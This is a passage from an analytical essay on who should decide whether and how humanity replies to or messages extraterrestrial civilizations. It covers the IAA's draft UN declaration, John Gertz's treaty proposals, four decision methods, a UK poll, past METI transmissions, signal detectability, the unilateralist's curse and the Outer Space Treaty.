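In September 1996 the academy's president, George Mueller, sent the paper to the foreign ministers of the 63 nations that the academy counted as members of COPUOS. The International Institute of Space Law had also endorsed it. Mueller asked each minister to consider having his government introduce the draft. A year later Michaud reported that several governments were interested but none had agreed to propose it. He wrote, "Apparently, each interested government would prefer that another government go first."

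The first government to raise the matter would take all the ridicule but benefit no more than the others. The academy's plan did not change that incentive, and sending a letter to 63 ministers at once may have made the problem worse, because each could assume that another would raise the matter.

So the International Academy of Astronautics asked for less, according to Ernst Fasan's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence Subcommittee 2000 Chairman's Report* (2000). The SETI committee had decided to seek official recognition for both declarations. Fasan and his colleagues reduced the request after taking advice from people who knew COPUOS well, including Vladimír Kopal, who chaired its Legal Subcommittee. They asked only that COPUOS mention the presentation briefly in its annual report and that the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs receive a copy of the paper for information and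 "possible further use", not that anyone adopt or even debate the draft.

Jill Tarter, a SETI astronomer, gave the presentation in Vienna on June 8, 2000, and the Czech representative supported the request. The committee agreed, and according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000), the office would keep a copy "on file for review". One delegation added that the subject did not necessarily require immediate action but deserved serious consideration in the future work of the committee and its Legal Subcommittee. Fasan ended his account with "we succeeded!", and the committee had indeed granted what he asked for.

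The Legal Subcommittee's agenda for 2001, which COPUOS settled at the same session, did not include the subject. Six countries wanted to discuss whether to draft a comprehensive convention on space law, the Czech Republic and Greece wanted to review the law on space debris, and Argentina wanted to discuss commercial activity in space. None of these proposals got onto the agenda either, because other delegations thought them too broad, unnecessary or premature. COPUOS added only one new subject, a draft convention on financial interests in mobile equipment. It could not agree even to discuss debris that was already in orbit, so it is hard to picture it reaching a consensus on what to tell another civilization.

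Some people still thought the route was worth pursuing. Lyall (2000), in *Communications with extraterrestrial intelligence*, urged lawyers to turn the principles of both declarations into a document that COPUOS could discuss, and eventually to seek a General Assembly declaration. Garrett and colleagues describe the two texts as broadly recognized by the international scientific community, which is true, but that recognition came from scientists rather than governments. The academy's SETI committee still labels the text a draft on its website. The 2026 Declaration again leaves consultations to a separate agreement, so the question is roughly where it was in 1989. The International Institute of Space Law started a working group on SETI and law in 2024, which would be a natural place to take up the old text again.

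By the time he wrote *Ten Decisions*, Michaud expected the UN to do nothing until after contact. He thought states with the right equipment might then rush to send their own messages, and that one or more governments might be able to prevent this by quickly proposing a coordinated plan, inside or outside the UN. Governments have no reason to spend time on the subject before a detection, and they would be in a hurry after one. Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever text already exists, so the draft on file in Vienna has a decent chance of mattering one day. If they used it, a few specialists in the 1990s would have framed the decision for everyone else.

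### Gertz's treaty

John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, thinks voluntary principles are hopeless and wants laws instead. In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), he argued that sending messages to other civilizations is diplomacy, and that nobody should start it without the UN Security Council's approval. A standing committee reporting to the Council would advise on whether and how to reply. It would include astronomers and experts in diplomacy, intelligence, emergency planning, economics and linguistics.

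Gertz also addressed a problem that the academy had not. Astronomers value openness, but sharing their data gives everyone the information needed to reply. He would tell the public about a detection but withhold the signal's coordinates until humanity had settled on a response. The committee could give linguists the message without the coordinates, which only a handful of approved astronomers would receive for follow-up observations. He conceded that keeping the coordinates secret would be difficult, since confirming a signal takes many telescopes. Secrecy would also make the discovery harder for outsiders to check and require a great deal of trust in the committee.

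Gertz ranked alternatives in case the Security Council would not set up the committee. The first was a coalition of states with suitable transmitters and receivers. The second was a US agency, in which case the committee advising on what Earth should say would report to the US president. Next came NASA's planetary protection office, and finally a privately funded congress of experts. Each alternative is easier to arrange than the one before it but represents fewer people.

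Gertz gave his committee the jobs of stopping messages and sending them, but his fallback arrangements are far more convincing for stopping them. He listed the United States, Russia, Ukraine, China, India, South Africa and Australia among the countries that could make a smaller treaty if a worldwide one proved impossible. These countries could agree to keep their own transmitters silent without anyone's permission, and the agreement might work rather well because only a handful of countries have serious equipment. But they would have no right to compose a reply for other nations.

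Seven years later, in *Interstellar Diplomacy*, Gertz (2023) warned that nations had done no planning for the aftermath of a detection. He proposed a treaty of 16 articles on how states should deal with extraterrestrial intelligence, whether biological or robotic. His reason, quoted in *Is anyone planning for diplomacy with an extraterrestrial civilization?* (Gough, 2023), is that any one country might currently signal by itself and "thereby encumber all humankind and its future generations".

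The Daily Beast's *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T* describes the main provisions. Every party could search for aliens, provided it did so for the benefit of all humankind, and would have to report any contact to the UN immediately. If the aliens seemed hostile, the UN could shut down communications from Earth to their home world. If they seemed friendly, the probe or institution that had made contact would get the legal rights of a human ambassador. A UN committee would vet every message to them, and the full General Assembly would then approve it. Gertz thus moved the final decision from the Security Council, where five states have a veto, to the General Assembly, which the academy had chosen in 1995.

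The treaty differs from the academy's draft mainly because it is binding and lets states check on each other. According to Gough, Gertz wants every SETI, space and astronomy program to be open to "intrusive inspection" by all signatories, with Chinese and American scientists receiving each other's data streams. That would make it harder to conceal a detection, which Gertz particularly fears China might do. This provision might also be the hardest to get governments to accept, since they would have to open their space programs to rivals to prepare for an event that may never happen.

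The difficulty with the approval procedure is that it vets messages one by one, which suits slow exchanges with distant stars. Gertz thinks another civilization is more likely to send a probe than a radio signal, and that the probe might carry an AI able to talk with us almost in real time. A committee and then an Assembly of more than 190 states cannot approve each sentence of a live conversation. They would have to choose a spokesperson and write a mandate saying in advance what that person could discuss, offer and refuse.

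The specialists The Daily Beast consulted liked the idea of a treaty but were less sure that countries would agree to one. John Traphagan, who had warned with Kenneth Wisian about states fighting over a signal, wanted representatives of all 195 countries to write it together so that the United States could not take over the process. Wisian doubted that governments that cannot agree to limit nuclear weapons would agree to such a treaty. Gertz replied that the world had taken decades to act even half-heartedly on climate change, and that aliens had until recently been "the stuff of tabloid newspapers".

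A treaty also binds only the states that join it. If the academy's draft had become a General Assembly declaration, it would have addressed every state but compelled none. *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, a review of the law, compares a UN treaty with "soft law" such as a declaration or resolution. Soft law seems the better first step, if only because the Outer Space Treaty began that way. But neither instrument would help much if it left "consultation" undefined.

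### Four ways to decide

The academy asked for consultations in 1989, 1995 and 2026 but never defined them. The 1995 draft came closest by naming a place and a list of participants, but it did not specify when a consultation would be finished or what would count as a result. Other groups have been no more precise. In February 2015, SETI experts at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science declared that "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must occur" before anyone sends a message, a condition too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been met.

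To fill this gap, Hatfield and Trueblood, an astrophysicist and a legal scholar at Oxford, compared four ways of deciding on a reply and found a serious problem with each.

Scientists could decide. They would understand the signal best, and they have experience from the Pioneer and Voyager messages. But they aren't experts on how much risk other people should accept. The 1970s teams also didn't consult widely among scientists with other views, backgrounds or nationalities. Hatfield and Trueblood point out that scientists disagree about the science and about what it means to represent anybody, so whoever chooses the team largely determines the answer.

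Elected representatives have a better claim to make value judgments for others, but at the world level many of them would answer to governments that are barely accountable to their own people. The academy's plan to have the General Assembly decide has this defect, and the delegates there also vote as their governments instruct them. A new elected body set up for the purpose might act faster, but Hatfield and Trueblood expect that few people would have heard of it and that people would be less inclined to accept its decisions.

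A referendum would let everyone take part directly, but elites tend to write the question, and the wording could affect the result. "Should Earth answer?" and "Should Earth wait until it knows more?" might both win comfortably in the same month. Hatfield and Trueblood also worry about unequal access to technology and about running one debate across many languages and political systems. They knew of only one official referendum on a related subject, in which voters in Denver, Colorado, rejected a seven-person commission on UFOs by 82 percent to 18 in 2010.

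A citizens' assembly works more like a jury. Organizers select people at random, in proportions that match the population, and the members deliberate before they decide. This is a fairly efficient way to consult the public, but almost everyone is left out. Those who are left out didn't choose the members and may see no reason to accept the assembly's decisions. Organizers also have to choose which characteristics to match, which is much harder for the whole world. In a world assembly of 200, each member would represent about 40 million people, and most countries would have no member.

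Hatfield and Trueblood conclude that none of the four would be enough alone. In their scheme, large regions such as the global north and the global south, rather than individual states, would nominate the scientists who lead the process. They also want to include politicians who specialize in science, such as the chairs of parliamentary science committees. Nominating by region avoids a contest between national delegations, but the global south has no office that could send a nomination, so governments would probably bargain over the names anyway.

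More promisingly, they remark that some citizens' assemblies write proposals which then go to a referendum. If randomly chosen people wrote the question, there would be much less reason to worry that elites control it, and the referendum would supply the wide participation that an assembly lacks. Scientists could explain what the signal is and how well anyone understands it. This process would take years. That hardly matters for a signal from fifty light-years away, although Michaud warned that politicians would feel pressure to respond publicly long before any reply was due. The process would be useless for a probe in the solar system unless people had done most of the work beforehand.

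### What British adults told a pollster

Hatfield and Trueblood's poll offered the public the same four choices. The polling company Survation surveyed 2,000 UK adults through an online panel on September 2–5, 2019, and weighted the answers by age, sex, region, income, education and past votes. The first question was about responding to an unambiguous message from a distant planet.

| Preferred way to decide | Share |
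|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists won easily, but without a majority. The other three options, which all give the decision to the public or its representatives, drew 37 percent in total. Almost a quarter of respondents had no view. Answers varied little between demographic groups. Hatfield and Trueblood asked similar questions at a science festival, a stargazing event and two schools, and got broadly similar results. When people could answer in their own words, they mostly wanted a mixture of the options, though a few suggested the broadcaster David Attenborough, the Queen, or flipping a coin.

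The second question was how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum on replying. Fifty-six percent would vote to initiate contact, 13 percent would vote against it, 10 percent would not vote, and 21 percent did not know. But only 11 percent wanted a referendum to decide the matter.

These figures reflect British opinion in one unusual week, when Parliament was fighting over Brexit. Hatfield and Trueblood found that the people they met were rather dissatisfied with both politicians and referendums, so some respondents may have chosen scientists because they disliked the other options. A sample of 2,000 is large enough to estimate the views of British adults to within a few percentage points, but the United Kingdom has less than one percent of the world's population. The poll cannot show what people think in Nigeria or Indonesia, where trust in scientists, politicians and foreign institutions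 may be quite different. Hatfield and Trueblood knew of no comparable poll on the first question.

Hatfield and Trueblood did find an earlier British poll on whether to communicate at all. In that 2015 YouGov poll, 46 percent were in favor, 33 percent were against and 21 percent were unsure. They consider this consistent with their own result, since supporters outnumber opponents in both. But opposition was two and a half times as high in the 2015 poll as in theirs, and the questions were worded differently. Opinions on a subject this remote are probably weakly held, and a frightening news story could change them considerably in a few days.

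Respondents also could not choose the United Nations, which both the academy and Gertz would have make the decision. "Elected representatives" is not a good substitute, because people may trust their own member of parliament and distrust an assembly of ambassadors, or the other way around. The question was also about responding in general, and someone who is happy for scientists to write a greeting may not want them to make an offer on humanity's behalf.

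People do not necessarily get the decision-maker they prefer. A few months after the survey, the COVID-19 pandemic gave governments a sudden scientific crisis that affected everybody, and Hatfield and Trueblood treated it as a rough analogue of contact. They knew of no country that had let an independent body of experts decide when to impose a lockdown. Nor did they see much demand for the public to decide. The leading British petition about the pandemic had about a tenth as many signatures as the leading one about Brexit, which had 6 million. Politicians made the decisions, with advice from scientists and different advice from rival groups that other scientists had set up.

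## Messages sent to the stars without general consent

In practice, whoever could get time on a transmitter has decided whether to message other civilizations. The academy's 1995 draft would have given that decision to the UN General Assembly. Radio engineers, a comics magazine, a music festival and a maker of tortilla chips have all helped send messages toward the stars, and none of them needed permission from anyone outside their projects.

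The earliest message came from one country and didn't claim to speak for everyone. In November 1962, scientists at a radar station in Crimea beamed the Morse code for "Mir" (Russian for peace), "Lenin" and "USSR" at Venus, which many scientists still thought might be habitable. Williams (2026) explains in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II* that they mainly wanted to test the station, which picked up the echo about four and a half minutes later. Later senders have usually addressed the stars on behalf of humanity.

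### Five messages and who approved them

In 1974 Frank Drake transmitted a 1,679-bit message, composed with Carl Sagan, at a ceremony to reopen the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico after a major upgrade. Arranged in a grid, the bits make a crude picture of a person, the Solar System and the telescope. Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Arecibo Message*, call it the most powerful broadcast sent into deep space up to that time. Drake directed the center that ran the telescope, so he was entitled to test it, and he treated the message as part of the test. He aimed it at M13, a star cluster 25,000 light-years away, so a reply would take 50,000 years. The British radio astronomer Martin Ryle nevertheless objected afterward that nobody should reveal Earth's position without wider agreement.

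NASA launched the two Voyager spacecraft in 1977 with a gold-plated record on each. Its earlier Pioneer spacecraft had carried plaques, which were first suggested by a journalist, Eric Burgess, according to *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part III* (Williams, 2026). For Voyager, Sagan, Drake and four colleagues chose more than a hundred images, about ninety minutes of music and greetings in 55 languages. They found many of the speakers around Cornell University, where Sagan and Drake taught. Because some people had complained about the naked figures on the Pioneer plaques, NASA refused a photograph of a nude couple, and the committee used silhouettes instead. A Georgian choir and a Navajo chant made the contents more representative, but the committee that chose them was not a representative body. The stakes were low, since neither spacecraft will pass near another star for about 40,000 years.

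Cosmic Call, sent in 1999, was harder to dismiss as symbolic. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer, led a team that used the 70-meter dish at Evpatoria in Crimea to transmit to four Sun-like stars. Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?* reports that the team did not consult other SETI researchers. An American company, Team Encounter, funded the project by charging members of the public to include their own text and pictures. These customers agreed to appear in the message, but they could not consent for anyone else. The signals should reach their targets between 2051 and 2069. Zaitsev's group transmitted again in 2001, 2003 and 2008, to a total of twenty stars within 100 light-years.

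Zaitsev was the first to do this systematically, but two Japanese astronomers had targeted a nearby star before him. In 1983 they used a dish at Stanford University to send thirteen pictures to Altair, less than 17 light-years away. They worked with *Weekly Shonen Jump*, a comics magazine celebrating its fifteenth anniversary (Williams, 2026, *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV*). The message ended with the word "toast" in Japanese and English and the chemical formula for alcohol, and it reached Altair around 2000.

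In October 2017, METI International, which Douglas Vakoch leads, joined the Barcelona music festival Sónar and a Catalan space institute in sending a message to Luyten's Star, about 12 light-years away. They used a radar near Tromsø, Norway. The message contained a short course in mathematics and timekeeping, followed by music. It should arrive in 2030, and a prompt answer would reach Earth around 2042, when many of the senders could still be alive. Gertz had complained the year before that Vakoch sought only the approval of "peers" and planned to apply for telescope time like any other astronomer.

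In all five cases, the owner of the equipment could have refused. Owners use that power to protect their own interests, as NASA did in its best-known veto, when it rejected a nude photograph.

### Votes on the content

In 2008 the social network Bebo ran a competition for a transmission called *A Message from Earth*. Users voted, and in October the Evpatoria dish sent the 501 winning entries toward Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away, where they should arrive in 2029.

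This was more democratic than anything on the Voyager record, since thousands of ordinary people helped to choose the message. But the organizers had already decided to transmit it. A user who thought humanity should keep quiet could only abstain, which would not stop the transmission, or vote for the least objectionable entry. A large turnout would have shown that people liked the competition, but might easily have been mistaken for public support for sending.

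Two later projects kept the questions apart. In 2018 the Arecibo Observatory invited teams to design a successor to Drake's message, and asked them only to design it. Palencia-Torres and colleagues, who won, picked a star 12.5 light-years away and worked out that each five-and-a-half-minute transmission would burn about 11 gallons of diesel. They left open whether anyone should send it, and the telescope collapsed in December 2020. Breakthrough Message, a contest announced in 2015 with a million-dollar prize pool, likewise promised not to transmit until there had been a wide debate in science and politics. Even the space scientist and novelist David Brin, one of METI's fiercest critics, approves of writing messages as practice for reading them, according to The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*

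The European Space Agency held no such debate on May 31, 2025, when it celebrated its fiftieth anniversary by broadcasting Johann Strauss's *Blue Danube* toward Voyager 1 from an antenna in Spain. Vienna's tourist board had promoted the idea to make up for the waltz's absence from Voyager's 1977 Golden Record. The spacecraft was the official target, but the radio waves continue past it. A waltz seems no more dangerous than the commands that space agencies send to their probes every day. Still, the broadcast shows that a publicity event can send a message to the stars without anyone being responsible for asking whether it counts as one.

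### The case for waiting

In February 2015, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 28 scientists, scholars and business leaders, including Brin and Elon Musk, released the statement that called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message. They argued that nobody knows what another civilization intends or can do, so nobody can predict how it would react.

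The signatories also went further than calling for discussion, demanding in words quoted by Universe Today that the decision rest on "a worldwide consensus" and not on the wishes of "a few individuals with access to powerful communications equipment". If a discussion ends in disagreement, somebody still has to decide whether to transmit, but under a consensus requirement, disagreement means that no message is sent. The signatories' critics have mostly attacked the consensus requirement, while Brin has mostly defended the call for discussion.

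Brin's complaint goes back to the 1990s, when he worked on the academy's rules with Michael Michaud and John Billingham, a former head of NASA's SETI program. Brin writes in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that their second document called for consultations before any new message, and that a small circle of radio astronomers later removed this provision at stage-managed meetings. All three men resigned from SETI committees in protest. Brin accuses Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, of protecting the senders. Shostak denies this and says he sees no clear criteria for regulating transmissions.

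Brin thinks the original wording could have worked without any legal force. Critics could have shown it to the authorities responsible for the Evpatoria dish, who would at least have asked Zaitsev why he opposed a few large international meetings. This seems plausible, because people who run public telescopes dislike controversy, though the authorities might also have welcomed the money from a paying customer.

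The case against METI also rests on the likely age of any civilization that answers. Humanity has been able to signal across interstellar distances for about a century. Gertz, who calls METI reckless endangerment of all mankind, points out that another civilization is very unlikely to be in its own first century of radio, so it is almost certainly far more advanced than ours. A modern army could destroy the best Roman legion in minutes, though only two thousand years separate them.

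A distant civilization could harm us without sending an invasion fleet, which Brin considers very unlikely. A projectile traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could do terrible damage, and a probe already in the solar system might steer an asteroid toward Earth. Brin offers these scenarios only to refute the claim that distant civilizations *cannot* hurt us. He accepts that a careful study of the dangers might find them small enough to allow some transmissions.

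Vidal and colleagues describe a gloomier argument from game theory, known as the "dark forest" after a Chinese science-fiction novel. If every civilization fears annihilation more than it values any gain from contact, and cannot tell whether a stranger is friendly, its safest strategy is to stay silent and attack any source it detects. This conclusion depends almost entirely on what civilizations are assumed to fear and want. Sagan made the opposite assumption, that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves before they can threaten anyone else. Brin replied that rabbits aren't aggressive either, yet they spread. At the 2015 meeting he called the subject an area "where opinion rules", a description that also applies to his own side's views.

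The objection about authority doesn't depend on any of these guesses. Gertz quotes Michaud's version of it: "Deliberately calling attention to ourselves is not science, but policy." If nobody can measure the risk, there is no special reason to trust a radio astronomer's estimate, and other people have reason to want a say in whether to take the risk.

### Can anyone hear us already?

Shostak answers that hiding is no longer possible. By his figures, reported in The Space Review, our ordinary broadcasts are between a hundred and a million times too weak for receivers like ours to detect at 100 light-years, but receivers improve about a hundredfold per century. At that rate, a civilization three centuries ahead of us could detect them. Any civilization able to harm us from another star would presumably be at least that advanced, so a few deliberate messages would make little difference.

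The physicist James Benford, working with Billingham, replied that an antenna able to detect this leakage would need an area of more than 20,000 square kilometers and would cost about $60 trillion with present technology. Shostak countered that aliens could use their own star's gravity as a lens and might make out our street lamps. Benford responded under Universe Today's article that the Sun's glare would hide the lamps.

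Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, made a more systematic comparison. The greatest distance *r* at which a given receiver can detect a signal follows the proportion

*r* ∝ √(*PG* / *Bν*)

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* is how tightly the antenna concentrates that power in one direction, *B* is the range of frequencies the signal occupies (its bandwidth), and *ν* is its frequency. Packing the same power into a narrower band makes it stand out better against the noise in the receiver. The table gives their rough estimates for a listener with one square kilometer of antenna. Its last column compares the volume of space in which each source is detectable, allowing for how often it transmits.

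| Source | Range in light-years | Detectable volume (Arecibo radar = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 200,000 | 1 |
| Goldstone radar (NASA), narrow band | 90,000 | 0.1 |
| Evpatoria radar, narrow band | 20,000 | 0.0003 |
| Carrier wave of one TV station | 50 | 0.03 |
| Lone Signal, a 2013 METI project | 1.5 | less than a trillionth |
| Mobile phones and TV content | 0.03 at most | less than a hundred-billionth |

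A carrier wave is the steady tone underneath a broadcast. A listener who detected it would learn that a transmitter exists, but not what the television program contained. Detecting the carrier takes a far smaller antenna than recovering the program, which may explain part of the disagreement with Benford and Billingham.

On these figures, Lone Signal's transmissions were undetectable even at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, and their target was about 18 light-years away, so they were both harmless and useless. An opera company's invitation in Klingon and a Doritos commercial were probably no easier to detect. Evpatoria's beam reached much farther, but it was so narrow and brief that it covered less space than the carrier wave of a single TV station. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that any watchers are much more likely to notice our radio leakage than any METI message sent so far.

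That supports Shostak about the chance that somebody, somewhere finds us, but a message may still make a difference to the stars it is aimed at. If a sender at Evpatoria spreads a message over 100 hertz instead of the 0.1 hertz assumed in the table, the formula gives a range shorter by a factor of √1000, or about 32, which leaves roughly 600 light-years. The four Cosmic Call stars are between 52 and 70 light-years away, around the limit at which the same listener could pick up a TV carrier wave. A civilization there with a square kilometer of antenna might miss our television and still receive Zaitsev's message clearly, if it were looking.

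The same arithmetic implies that the 1974 message could be detected, although Brin excuses it because he believes Drake and Sagan designed it to be undetectable in practice. The message switched between frequencies 10 hertz apart. A signal about that wide from the Arecibo radar would have a range of some 20,000 light-years, so an antenna of about 1.6 square kilometers could receive it in M13. The message was safe mainly because of the delay, rather than its faintness.

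Leakage also varies greatly by direction. NASA aims its radio beams at its spacecraft, which mostly stay near the plane of the planets. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports that an observer in line with Earth and Mars would have been inside a beam meant for Mars 77 percent of the time between 2005 and 2024. It is too late to hide from anyone in that direction, but it may not be too late to hide from observers in most of the sky.

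Brin adds a simpler objection by asking why anyone would work so hard to attract aliens' attention if they have already detected us. As Michaud put it, "The advocates of Active SETI want their efforts to have consequences." This is a problem for people who say that a message changes nothing. Vakoch can answer it, because he thinks other civilizations may know about us and be waiting for a deliberate greeting, in which case a message tells them that we want to talk. His position is consistent, but it gives up the comparison with radar, since the sender is now inviting contact on behalf of people who may not want it.

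Shostak's reply is also a better defense of past messages than of future ones. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that effective METI would require transmitting for hundreds or thousands of years, and they do not think anyone can say with confidence whether that would be worth the risk. In 2015 Vakoch wanted to use Arecibo to message stars within about 80 light-years, alongside its radar work. Such a project would repeatedly transmit with far more power in chosen directions than Cosmic Call did, so its supporters could hardly defend it by pointing out that earlier messages were weak.

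### The cost of silence

Zaitsev thought silence was the greater danger. If every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody hears anything. He compared humanity to a prisoner in a one-man cell with no right to send a message out, and warned that civilizations which hide because of "farfetched fears are doomed to extinction". He proposed that the standard estimate of how many civilizations we might detect include a term for the fraction brave enough to transmit. Brin answered that if older and more powerful civilizations are keeping quiet, they may know something we don't.

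Zaitsev was right that waiting can do harm. If another civilization could help us survive a disaster, every year of silence delays that help by a year, and people who insist on waiting are also making a choice for everyone. But silence is easier to undo than a message. That is a reason to wait for a while, though it becomes a weaker reason to keep waiting as time passes.

Shostak suspects that the critics' approach would mean waiting forever. He argues that if even a tiny chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, no discussion can end in permission. He told the 2015 meeting that he did not know "what the decision metric is", meaning how anyone would tell that a message had become acceptable.

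Brin points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who were worried about the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms agreed on precautions, and the research went ahead. He proposes starting with a similar meeting, open to many disciplines and followed by the public online. He also argues that no moratorium could last, because within a decade or two private individuals would own lasers able to signal across many light-years.

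The precedent is encouraging, but the biologists could run experiments to find out whether their fears were justified, and relax the precautions as the results came in. No experiment short of contact could test the fears about METI. And if private lasers make a permanent ban impossible, they also make it easy to ignore whatever the meeting decides. Shostak's question about the metric is therefore still a good one. The critics could partly answer it by setting a deadline for the discussion and specifying in advance who decides if it ends without agreement.

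### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, makes a more general argument against acting alone. The argument concerns a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects the whole group. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own judgment, the action goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic estimate is favorable, even if all the others are unfavorable. The group therefore acts more often than it should, although nobody in it is selfish or especially careless. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

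Suppose that a certain transmission really would be harmful, and that ten independent actors have the equipment to send it. Each has only a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. So the chance that at least one of them sends it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent, eight times the error rate of any single actor. With fifty actors it would be 92 percent. If sending required six of the original ten to agree, the chance would be about three in a million.

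These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they rarely are. METI enthusiasts read the same papers and share many of the same hopes. If all ten always made the same mistake together, the chance would be 5 percent under either rule, and voting would add no protection. The true figures probably lie between these two cases. The calculation also assumes that METI is harmful, so it cannot be evidence of that. It does show that the danger grows with the number of people who own transmitters, even if none of them becomes less careful.

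Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" and describe several ways to follow it. The easiest is to talk before acting, so that everyone can share evidence and catch each other's mistakes. Zaitsev gave up that chance in 1999 by not consulting other SETI researchers.

Someone who can't consult the others can still reason about them. My decision to transmit matters only if nobody else has transmitted already. If a dozen people with equally good dishes have looked at the same question and held back, that is some evidence that I have overestimated the benefits, and I should demand a stronger case than I otherwise would. (It is weaker evidence if they never considered the question, or merely couldn't get the telescope time.)

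An actor can also defer to what the group would decide, through a majority or an established institution, even while privately disagreeing. This remedy is the hardest to apply to METI because humanity has no institution for making that decision. A would-be sender could defer to the 28 signatories, the academy's SETI committee or an opinion poll, and each might lead to a different decision.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning can block good acts. A whistleblower would have to keep quiet because her colleagues had, and a scientist with a correct but unpopular theory would have to go along with the majority. Vakoch might be in that position. If a message would bring great benefits and most people with transmitters are too timid to send it, one determined optimist who sends it benefits everyone. The curse is also weaker when acting alone is hard or risky for the person who does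 it, because people then hold back for reasons unrelated to the merits.

Giving everyone a veto would produce the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic government would decide for the world. Suppose a transmission would be beneficial, and each of the UN's 193 members has a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If all of them must agree and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86 percent. This is the best version of Shostak's complaint, and it counts against the signatories' demand for consensus but not their demand for discussion. Majority rule avoids both problems, provided people accept the group that votes.

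The theory also assumes that the actors agree about what is valuable and differ only over the facts, which isn't entirely true of the METI dispute. Two people could agree on the odds of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the chance of meeting another civilization is worth the risk. Pooling evidence won't settle that disagreement, and whoever transmits anyway imposes a preference on everyone else, which seems worse than making an honest mistake.

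### Rules for transmitters

Gertz does not expect enthusiasts to restrain themselves, so he wants governments to control the equipment. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission could ban METI transmissions, and the National Science Foundation could bar them from the telescopes it funds. National legislatures could make METI a crime. He thinks the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for their citizens' activities in space, may already forbid it, though he doubts that American courts would let private individuals enforce a treaty.

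Gertz also suggests using export controls on military technology. Some METI supporters have talked about transmitting the entire internet, and one of the scientists behind *The Search for Technosignatures* has suggested sending a large language model. Under American rules, anyone who gives militarily useful information to a foreign entity may need a license, and Gertz calls an alien civilization "the ultimate foreign entity". Supporters could answer that the internet is exempt because it is already public, but Gertz replies that it is public only on Earth.

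His proposed amendment to the treaty would prohibit deliberate signals to other stars that are more intense than a television tower's. This threshold is simple, but intensity is a poor measure of how easily a signal can be detected. By Haqq-Misra and colleagues' figures, Lone Signal's beam was about three thousand times as intense as a TV station's carrier wave, yet far harder to detect because its power was spread over a much wider band. The amendment would have banned Lone Signal's message even though nobody could have detected it. A better limit would use the estimated distance at which a signal could be detected, taking bandwidth into account, and perhaps the number of stars in the beam.

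Gertz would also restrict accidental signals. Operators of powerful radars would pause whenever an asteroid or satellite they were tracking crossed the plane of the Milky Way or passed in front of a star, so that the beam did not continue toward possible listeners. This is much harder to justify, because astronomers use radar to work out whether asteroids will hit Earth, which is a better-established danger than hostile aliens. Shostak objects that limits on powerful transmissions could "hamstring every future generation", and Haqq-Misra and colleagues judge that the benefits of ordinary radio use probably outweigh the risk of detection.

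The ban on deliberate messages would be less disruptive, since it would stop only a handful of projects, none of which anyone depends on. Gertz considers it inconceivable that anyone would go to jail. He expects most people to obey the law, and he doubts that the directors and staff of a large transmitter would help anyone break it. The directors at Evpatoria and Tromsø were willing to help, but no law prohibited it. They might well have refused if one had, and in those years a sender without a large dish had few other options. A law that relies on their refusal will be less effective once a sender can buy a suitable laser and set it up at home.

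## The Outer Space Treaty and asteroid response

Gertz thinks METI may already be forbidden by the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose formal title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The treaty names no person or body entitled to represent humanity, although it is a natural place to look for one because its language about mankind is grander than that of most laws.

### Mankind in the treaty's text

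Under Article I, states that explore or use space must do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and this activity is "the province of all mankind". The same article leaves every state free to explore and use space, so in practice each government decides for itself what benefits everyone else. Article I creates no body to decide this on mankind's behalf, whereas the later rules that made the deep seabed a common heritage did create one.

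Article V comes closest to appointing a representative for humanity, since it requires states to regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind". An ordinary envoy takes instructions from a government and reports back to it, but astronauts get no instructions from mankind. The rest of the article is mostly about their safety, and requires states to help astronauts in distress and return them promptly to the country that registered their spacecraft. Under Article VIII, that country keeps jurisdiction and control over the crew. If an astronaut on the Moon met an extraterrestrial, her own government could order her to keep quiet, and her title of envoy would give her no authority to propose a trade on humanity's behalf.

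Article XI gives the Secretary-General the role of passing on information, but not the authority to reply for anyone. States agree to tell the Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their activities in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and the Secretary-General should be ready to share this information immediately.

The people who signed the Outer Space Treaty had authority only from their own governments, and Article XVI lets any member state withdraw on a year's notice. If countries ever used the treaty to make a promise to another civilization, such as never to send a probe to its star, a member could withdraw before news of the promise reached even the nearest star.

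### A private message under Articles VI and IX

Two articles of the Outer Space Treaty could apply if a company sent a greeting to a nearby star from its own dish without consulting anyone. Article VI makes states responsible for national activities in outer space, including private ones, which require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Article IX requires a state to consult others before it or its nationals do something that might cause harmful interference.

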